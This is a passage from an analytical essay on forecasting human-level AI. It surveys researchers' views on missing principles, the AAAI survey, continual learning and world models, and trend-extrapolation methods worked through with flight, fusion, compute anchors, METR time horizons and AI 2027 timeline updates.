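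Another commenter there replied to Deutsch that creativity is just search, guided by experience with similar problems. A critic answered that this was like saying dark matter is just physics, since nobody could yet make the search work. Both were right at the time. The open question was whether experience could make the search efficient enough.

### What researchers say is missing

The best-known recent call for a new principle comes from Ilya Sutskever, who helped train the 2012 photo-recognition network and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry less of what they learn over to new situations.

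Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then create more.

Evolution could explain why people learn to see or walk so well, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but it can't easily explain why they learn recent skills such as mathematics and programming so well. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than AI does. He thinks this points to "some machine learning principle" that he has ideas about but won't discuss. He names one possible obstacle: nerve cells may do more computing than people think, in which case part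 of the gap would be due to compute.

Sutskever said in the interview that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He clarified within days that he expected present methods to keep improving, but thought "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI. A world model predicts what will happen in an environment, including the effects of an action. LeCun told students in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes his alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, which builds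 an internal representation of its surroundings instead of learning mainly which word comes next.

LeCun sounds like Brooks, but he is asking for a smaller change. His architecture is also a neural network that learns by prediction, so it would be a new design based on the principle that deep learning already uses, or in Brooks's terms, another aeroplane.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of a situation that a program can manipulate by rules. Symbols are the oldest idea in AI, so Marcus is mainly asking engineers to combine two known methods. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test how well a system handles novelty, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*,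 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a similar definition and goes much further. It argues that AI learns too slowly for scale to help, and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Big Technology in early 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning (learning from new experience after training ends) and better memory. The AI Corner quotes him saying that he can't imagine present methods proving a dead end. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April he also named reasoning and consistency as problems. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that by October he expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full cognitive range of the brain, within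 two to three years.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a critic objects that Hassabis doesn't seem sure he knows everything that is missing. Wilbur Wright's 1901 list of what flight required was also incomplete, as it left out the lift data and the propeller. The brothers quickly supplied both, but nobody could have guaranteed that beforehand.

Brooks, Deutsch and Sutskever call for a principle that nobody has published, while LeCun, Marcus, Hall and Hassabis call for inventions whose purpose they can already describe. None of them claims that a law of nature forbids human-level AI.

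### What the AAAI survey measured

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its presidential panel's report, AAAI (2025). Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents in total, of whom 67 percent worked in academia and 53 percent in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

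The 76 percent figure probably describes far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer. Only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 36 percent answered those on *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI theme drew a similar share, about 150 to 170 people answered and 110 to 130 of them were doubtful. People who choose a theme may also hold stronger views on it than those who skip it.

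The question doesn't separate the two groups of critics either. Hassabis, who thinks AGI may need one or two breakthroughs beyond scaling, could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2029. Brooks, who expects it to take far longer, could give the same answer. The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest, when teaching models to reason by reinforcement learning was new, so respondents may have disagreed about whether that counted as a current approach.

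### Does AI need to keep learning?

To pass Kokotajlo's test, a missing piece must be one that AI needs and that engineers are unlikely to find soon. Continual learning is a good candidate, and both Sutskever and Hassabis name it as missing.

The argument that AI needs to learn on the job starts from how people work. Sutskever says that a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead, so he pictures a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who could learn any job. Much of what a worker has to know, such as why a customer left or which machine jams, isn't in any training data.

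Present models have fixed parameters after training. They can use new information only if it is in their context window, the text they can take in at once. LeCun's figures give an idea of how long a window would last a person at work. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he says a typical model trains on 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading twelve hours a day 400,000 years to get through. That is about 285 tokens a minute. At that rate, an eight-hour day comes to 137,000 tokens, so a window of a million tokens would hold about seven working days. A working year of 240 days would need 33 million tokens.

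An AI that did a job for a year would therefore need some way to retain what matters, but it might not have to change its parameters. People forget most of what they read and keep notes, and an AI can keep notes too. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar puzzle games in 2026, it wrote down the level it was on, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. So AI needs the function of continual learning, but the biological method is only one way to provide it.

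The second half of the test gives the sceptics less support. Psychologists showed in 1989 that training a simple network on new material can wipe out what it knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Decades of work haven't removed the problem, which is evidence that it is hard. But companies already get around it at great expense by training new models on old and new material together, and better notes and cheaper retraining could close much of the gap without any new principle. People can say exactly what continual learning has to do, and the rest of the system works without it, so it is an engineering gap by the rule that separated the gliders of 1900 from nuclear power.

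### Does AI need a model of the physical world?

LeCun's favourite evidence for world models is driving. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that nobody has built a level-5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person can. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes his conclusion that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard.

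Whether AI needs a good model of the physical world depends on the goal. A system that did nearly all intellectual work would meet the definition of human-level AI used here, even if it couldn't drive. Mathematicians and programmers don't seem to need much physical skill, and neither do the models that now do their work. An AI that had to run experiments by hand, perform surgery or repair a boiler would need a good physical model. A system without one would not count as AGI under Hassabis's definition.

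LeCun's argument that engineers won't find the missing principle soon rests partly on how little practice a teenager needs to learn to drive. But he also points out, Xataka reports, that a four-year-old has already received more raw data through sight and touch than the largest language model. A rough calculation supports him. Four years contain about 16,000 waking hours, and if the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, that comes to $1.2\times10^{14}$ bytes. A language model trained on thirty trillion tokens, at three bytes each, receives $0.9\times10^{14}$. By the time a teenager learns to drive, the total from sight is several times larger. Sutskever raises the same objection, recalling that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he adds that a five-year-old has seen little variety.

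A child learns from years of general experience and can later learn to drive in hours, which is similar to pretraining an AI model on a mass of data and then teaching it a particular skill. LeCun's two facts therefore suggest that AI lacks the right data and a good way to learn from it, which is an engineering gap. The comparison is limited because one moment of video looks much like the next, so video carries less new information per byte than text.

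The AAAI panel reached a similar view in its chapter on embodied AI. Its members think a system can't learn how to act by passively reading text or watching video, so it has to interact with something. They also see "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots with human-level performance, and think researchers may already have most of the building blocks. Sutskever says robots learn dexterous movements from vast numbers of trials in simulation, but a robot that picks up a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person seems to him very far off.

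That speed of learning is the strongest remaining argument for a missing principle, because it appears in every field where people learn from few examples. Sutskever is in a position similar to Szilard's in 1934, able to describe what he needs but not to demonstrate it. However, Sutskever knows that fast learning is possible because people do it, whereas Szilard had no example of a nuclear chain reaction.

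### Claimed limits and what happened to them

Some claims about what current methods can't do are specific enough to check.

| Claimed limit | Who has named it | By December 2026 | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger language models won't solve novel ARC puzzles | Chollet | Models solve them | A new method, then more compute |
| Language models retrieve but don't invent | LeCun | False in mathematics | Both, in unknown shares |
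| Learning from experience and reward can't create knowledge | Deutsch | False in mathematics, unsettled elsewhere | Both, in unknown shares |
| Models don't keep learning after training | Sutskever, Hassabis | Stands, though notes help | |
| Models learn from far more examples than people need | Sutskever | Stands | |
| Models handle the physical world poorly | LeCun | Stands | |
| The present basic design won't reach human level | Brooks | Untested | |

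The ARC results show most clearly how scale and method can each contribute to progress. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much bigger effort, solved about 5 percent in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with 172 times as much compute for its reasoning. Chollet had been right that bigger language models alone wouldn't solve the puzzles, but that limit lasted only until someone found a new method, which he credited for the improvement.

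His organisation, ARC Prize, then made a harder test out of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Astra scored 63 percent, and 99 percent with new adapter software from its provider. The trained model was the same both times, so no measure of training compute would have predicted the 36-point gain. ARC Prize also found that Astra builds precise symbolic models of the games. Marcus fairly called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had asked for symbolic models when few others did. But if Astra learned to write them during training, engineers didn't have to build the symbolic machinery by hand. OpenAI hasn't said enough to settle whether Astra did, and Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is.

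AI has improved at mathematics faster than almost anyone expected. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that a model OpenAI trained in 2021 scored 55 percent on a test of simple word problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60. At the time, people expected mathematics to be one of the last fields that AI would change. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

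A larger release followed on 6 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, covering 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one ranking. A single unreleased model produced them, mostly from one standard prompt, using an average of three hours' worth of compute per solution. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly a tenth of them counting by family, or nearly a fifth counting by manuscript. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts that lacked computer-checked proofs.

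These results refute the claim that language models only retrieve, because a model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written. Some results also contradicted what experts believed. Later in October, OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast certain problems can be solved. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 families could use them to do many new things.

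It's hard to say whether scale or method explains the result, because OpenAI hasn't described how it trained the model. Its pretraining loss had fallen to a record low, which suggests better pretraining, but the reasoning stage that made o3 so much better than GPT-4o was a new method. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, thinks the system could be a step towards AGI or just a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, the proof-checking language, with no generality.

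Lean can't be the whole explanation. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary prose, without a proof checker. The Navier–Stokes proof also suggests this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean code and the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

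After the first of these results, LeCun restated his claim in Seoul, saying that language models do well at mathematics and programming because the sequences in those fields are predictable. That poorly describes proofs that specialists had failed to find for decades. Marcus's version, that models do best where answers are verifiable, fits the evidence better. Whether a mathematical answer is right doesn't depend on who checks it, so a model can train on enormous numbers of problems and learn from each mistake.

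Sutskever says that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone scores the result, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Machine learning researchers call this running sense of how things are going a value function, and Sutskever thinks people have a very robust one, perhaps supplied partly by emotions. He describes a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and stayed articulate and good at puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

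A manager's decision or a research programme may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can repeat it a million times. If AI's remaining weakness lies there, it lacks a good value function for work that is hard to check. Sutskever says that anything a model can learn with a value function it can also learn without one, only more slowly. If he is right, even this gap is a matter of quantity, though learning without a value function could take longer than anyone can wait.

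Deutsch has a better reply to the proofs than LeCun does. He can say that people chose the problems and the guesses could be checked by logic, so the model only had to guess well. Creating a new explanation of the physical world also requires noticing that something needs explaining and inventing the concepts to explain it. Hassabis has proposed a direct test of this, which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would refute most of Deutsch's claim, but a failure might show only that the system had too little training text, because developers would have to leave out nearly all the text that today's models learn from.

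## Forecast from a measurable shortfall

If AI needs only more of something people can measure, a forecaster can calculate a date. The method, called trend extrapolation, starts with naming the scarce quantity and the level the device needs. The forecaster then fits a curve to the quantity's past growth, finds when the curve reaches that level, and adds time for everything else. For steady growth, the time until the crossing is

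$$t=\frac{\ln(\text{needed}/\text{current})}{g}$$

Here $g$ is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every year has $g = 0.69$, and one that grows by 10% every year has $g = 0.095$.

### Flight, worked as a forecast

By Chanute's figures, the lightest steam engine went from 60 pounds per horsepower in about 1886 to 10 in 1901. Its power-to-weight ratio grew sixfold in fifteen years, or 12.7 percent a year, so $g$ was 0.119. The Wrights asked manufacturers for an engine of 25 pounds per horsepower, which gives

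$$t=\frac{\ln(60/25)}{0.119}\approx 7.3\ \text{years}$$

That puts the crossing in 1893, ten years before the first flight.

The figure of 25 came from the Wrights' own design, which nobody had in 1886. Other reasonable levels give later dates.

| Level needed | Pounds per horsepower | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| What the Wrights asked manufacturers for | 25 | 1893 |
| The engine they built | 17 | 1897 |
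| Goose muscle, from Maxim's estimate | 14 | 1898 |
| A 200-pound engine driving propellers like Langley's | 12½ | 1899 |

Halving the weight allowed per horsepower delays the forecast date by $\ln 2/g$, or about six years. The forecast also depends on the starting figure. On paper, Stringfellow's 1868 engine had passed three of these four levels before Chanute's trend began, though its stated weight excluded water and fuel.

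All four dates fall before 1903 because the Wrights still had to find good wing data, an efficient propeller and a method of control. No formula covers that last step, so nobody in 1893 could have calculated when someone would complete it. Wright thought earlier experimenters had worked in the wrong order by spending thousands of dollars on engines for machines nobody could control. Lilienthal saved that money by using gravity as his motor. Chanute told the same audience in 1901 that light engines had greatly improved the prospects, but that someone had to solve stability before fitting one.

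A crossing date is therefore an estimate of when one shortage ends. The device can come later, as the aeroplane did, or sooner if a better design lowers the level needed.

### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of forecast on the costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates by extending each trend using only the data available then, and compared them with what happened.

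Their model treats the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't cancel the shocks. If the shocks have standard deviation $K$ and the forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ past yearly changes, the typical error $\tau$ years ahead is

$$K\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. With $K=0.15$ and fifteen years of data, for example, the forecast is typically off by 17 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.8 after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

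Dividing that error by $g$ gives the error in the date. For a cost that falls by 10 percent a year, the typical error in a ten-year forecast shifts the date by about six years. The same error in a quantity that nearly triples every year shifts it by about seven months. Faster trends therefore give more precise dates, though Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks.

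The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in constant dollars. For decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three, so they did no better than a simple trend line would have.

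Technology forecasts have been most accurate in computing. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. But about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, far more than in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, materials, health and defence. In *the future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) writes that extending the trends of 1966 would have overestimated progress in transport, materials and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics.

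That is encouraging for forecasts of compute, but forecasting human-level AI also requires predicting what the compute will do. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that Americans of that period were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself, and that expertise barely helped with either.

### Fusion: the level was known and the trend stopped

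Fusion looks ideal for this method. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from their nuclei, and to keep burning it has to make heat as fast as it loses it. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what that takes. In a later form, his condition is

$$n\,T\,\tau_E\ \ge\ \frac{12\,T^2}{\langle\sigma v\rangle\,E}$$

where $n$ is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, $T$ is the temperature and $\tau_E$ is the confinement time, meaning the plasma's heat divided by the rate at which it leaks away. On the right, $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature, and $E$ is the energy each reaction leaves in the plasma. Physicists call the left side the triple product. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, it has to reach about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre.

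Between the late 1960s and 1996, the best triple product in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, rose more than 10,000-fold, doubling about every two years. Japan's JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 1996. It needed one more doubling to reach the target, which the formula puts in 1998.

No magnetic machine had beaten JT-60U's figure by 2025. Most of the progress had come from building bigger machines, because a bigger plasma holds its heat longer. The next one, ITER, an international project in France, was due to start in 2016, but its 2024 schedule has research beginning in 2034 and use of the full fuel mixture in 2039.

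The trend over time had depended on spending. Some forecasters allow for this by using Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright (no relation to the brothers) proposed in 1936. It relates falling costs to the total number of units built rather than to time. In tests that Farmer and Lafond cite, it was about as accurate as extending a trend in time. The two methods can give very different forecasts when construction stops, as it did for large tokamaks. In 1976, American planners accounted for spending by estimating a different date for each of several fusion budgets. They projected a demonstration plant by about 1990 under the largest budget and possibly never under the smallest. From the 1980s on, Congress mostly provided less than the smallest budget.

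Reaching the level was also a smaller step towards a power station than it sounded. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which crushes fuel pellets with lasers, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from about 2.1. But in the 2022 shot the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The magnetic fusion record for total energy, 69 megajoules at Britain's JET in 2023, also took more heating energy than it returned. A power station needs to run almost continuously, make its own tritium (one of the two forms of hydrogen used as fuel) and have walls that survive the neutrons. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion within two decades. He had the right principle, and Lawson was then working out the right quantity to measure, but these weren't enough to predict when the remaining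 problems would be solved.

### Vehicle speed: a trend with no reason to continue

The Wrights' Flyer moved through the air at 31 miles per hour in 1903. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 in May 1969. That is an 800-fold increase in 65 years, with a $g$ of 0.102. Light travels about 27,000 times faster than Apollo 10 did, so the formula gives

$$t=\frac{\ln 27{,}000}{0.102}\approx 100\ \text{years}$$

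and a crew reaches the speed of light in about 2069. Nothing in the arithmetic shows that relativity forbids it. No crew since 1969 has gone appreciably faster than Apollo 10, because leaving Earth for the Moon takes about that speed and no later mission needed more.

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, made a bolder forecast in a magazine article of May 1961. *PREDICTION*, a 1996 mailing-list post about the article, quotes his claim that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982". He also expected anyone born after 2000 to live forever, barring accidents. Stine's speed curve was superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. A curve like that can reach infinity on a definite date:

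$$v=\frac{A}{T-t}$$

As the year $t$ approaches $T$, the speed grows without limit, and a small change in the early data can move $T$ by years. Some AI forecasts use the same kind of curve.

### Compute anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of AI based on compute. She wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able to afford it.

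Ajeya Cotra used biology to set a range for the computation needed to train transformative AI. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of thirty. The nervous systems of all our ancestors and their relatives performed perhaps 10<sup>41</sup> over the course of evolution. She placed estimates for training networks about as large as the brain between these two figures. Spreading her probability over all the estimates gave her a median forecast of about 2050 for transformative AI.

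Figures published since then allow a rough recalculation. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020, and training the leading Anthropic models of 2026 took at most about 10<sup>26</sup>. If better methods also cut the compute needed threefold each year, matching those models with 2020 methods would have taken up to 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. That upper limit implies growth of nearly eightfold a year, or a $g$ of 2.06.

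| Operations needed, with 2020 methods | Crossing at that growth |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup>, one human life to thirty | 2021 |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 2027 |
| 10<sup>35</sup> | 2033 |
| 10<sup>41</sup>, all of evolution | 2040 |

The levels differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, but the dates differ by only 19 years, and the last is ten years before Cotra's median. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, whereas a threefold yearly gain halves it in under eight months. If compute and methods together only doubled each year from now on, the dates for the same levels would span 56 years. The threefold figure is an average over text prediction, so it may not hold for every ability.

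The forecast in the 10<sup>24</sup> row was wrong, since nobody had transformative AI in 2021. Either that compute level was too low or something besides compute was missing, and the table can't show which.

Cotra has revised her date several times. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now pictured a lower bar, AI that could automate much of research. Part of the change therefore came from the lower bar rather than the trend. In a 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo, she guessed that it would take about 13 years to automate nearly all jobs that people can do remotely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November 2026 she thought some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

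### METR's task-length trend

A forecaster who measures AI ability directly doesn't have to guess how much ability a given amount of compute will produce. METR, where Cotra now works, gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people took to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, according to a curve fitted to its results. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

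From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Suppose the level needed is 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes 7.4 doublings, so at that rate the horizon would reach 2,000 hours at the start of 2029. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Crossing |
|---|---|
| None | Start of 2029 |
| Level needed is one working month | Mid-2027 |
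| Level needed is three working years | Mid-2029 |
| Opus 4.6's horizon was really 66 hours | Start of 2028 |
| Opus 4.6's horizon was really 5 hours | Mid-2029 |
| The horizon doubles every 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| The horizon grows tenfold a year | Spring 2028 |

METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few harder ones to test it with. METR had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, put recent growth at about tenfold a year but expected it to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

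The shape of the curve matters even more than these numbers. METR (2026) sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do a task of any length that people can do, so growth would eventually have to become superexponential. Suppose that each doubling takes a fixed fraction $\epsilon$ less time than the one before. If the first takes $d$ months, infinitely many take

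$$d+d(1-\epsilon)+d(1-\epsilon)^2+\dots=\frac{d}{\epsilon}$$

With $d=4.7$ months, if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon reaches infinity 47 months after February 2026, in early 2030. If each takes 20 percent less, it does so in early 2028. METR says there is little data on this percentage and that the best-known forecasting model is highly sensitive to it. An infinite horizon is less absurd than Stine's infinite speed because no physical law forbids it, but its forecast date is just as sensitive to the assumptions.

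Critics question what the horizon measures. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores every task, that the tasks involve no other agents, and that mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people from too narrow a group. METR acknowledges the problems with the tasks, and notes that most work that takes a person months involves other people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that nobody has data for success rates of 95 or 99 percent.

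On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

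### AI 2027 and its authors' dates

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. It relied on METR's trend, which it projected would speed up until AI could do software tasks that take people years. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He accepts that such a detailed story is unlikely to be right in every part.

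Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates then moved later, and earlier again. Lifland's median for AGI was 2035 in January 2026, and Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028, partly because he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for a replacement for the time horizon. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said it was unclear what horizon, or whether any finite one, would correspond to automating programming. Their favourite alternative was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

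In November they shortened their dates sharply. The main reason was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the measured figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase, so AI alone accounts for a speed of about

$$1+0.8\times 0.9\approx 1.7$$

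times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed by then. It is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several simple extrapolations support the 2027 forecast for the AI researcher. Extrapolating from AI's judgment in choosing research gives July to September 2027, from Anthropic's own automation figures late 2027, and from self-reported uplift mid-2028.

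The agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the extrapolations rely on data from one company, and some use informal polls in which its staff estimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with overall progress that has only doubled. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying it could help competitors. A forecast that changed from 2035 to a fair chance of 2027 within ten months should have had wide error bars both before and after the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change was in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

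### Naam's objection

Eleven days after that update, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with how AI agents perform on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, horizons inferred from an index of test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. Horizons on the original *AI 2027* curve were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. For the best models on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

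OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures that allow a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Assume, as METR does, that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises. Placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on that scale gives these horizons:

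| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Each column has two data points, so the figures are crude. The October figure at 80 percent is still close to what Naam's ratio implies, and he is right that the 80 percent horizon has grown far more slowly than forecast. But at 50 percent, the horizon doubled about every five months, almost as fast as METR's trend. The horizon is much shorter on real work, but its growth rate depends on how reliable the agent has to be.

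Naam answers critics who object that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at 80 percent. If one task in ten can't be done as the researcher described it, an agent has to succeed on 89 percent of the others to reach 80 overall. Anthropic's position is harder to judge because it hasn't published comparable data, which Naam criticises. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could account for part of the improvement in OpenAI's figures.

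His criticism applies most directly to forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon, a method Lifland and colleagues had begun to move away from in August. Their November dates depend mainly on how fast research is going. An agent that fails half the time can speed up research if a person can easily check its work and try again, and METR found that people were still in charge at Anthropic and gained mostly by using AI as an assistant. If AI replaced those people, nobody would be left to catch its failures, so the 80 percent horizon is the more relevant measure for forecasting that. At OpenAI, it grew by about three minutes in seven months.

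## Forecast when a principle may be missing

A forecaster can extend a trend only if someone can measure what is missing. If human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, no curve can show how close researchers are to it, just as no curve in 1934 could have shown Szilard how close he was to fission. The forecaster can still ask how often people have succeeded at similar things and how long it took them. That frequency is called a base rate, and the past cases are called a reference class.

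### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest base rate uses only a thing's own record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be of tomorrow's sunrise if they know only that the Sun has risen every day so far. He assumed a fixed but unknown chance per day, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

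$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This amounts to adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, to the real record. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting each year from 1957 to 2020 as a failed trial gives 64 failures. The rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

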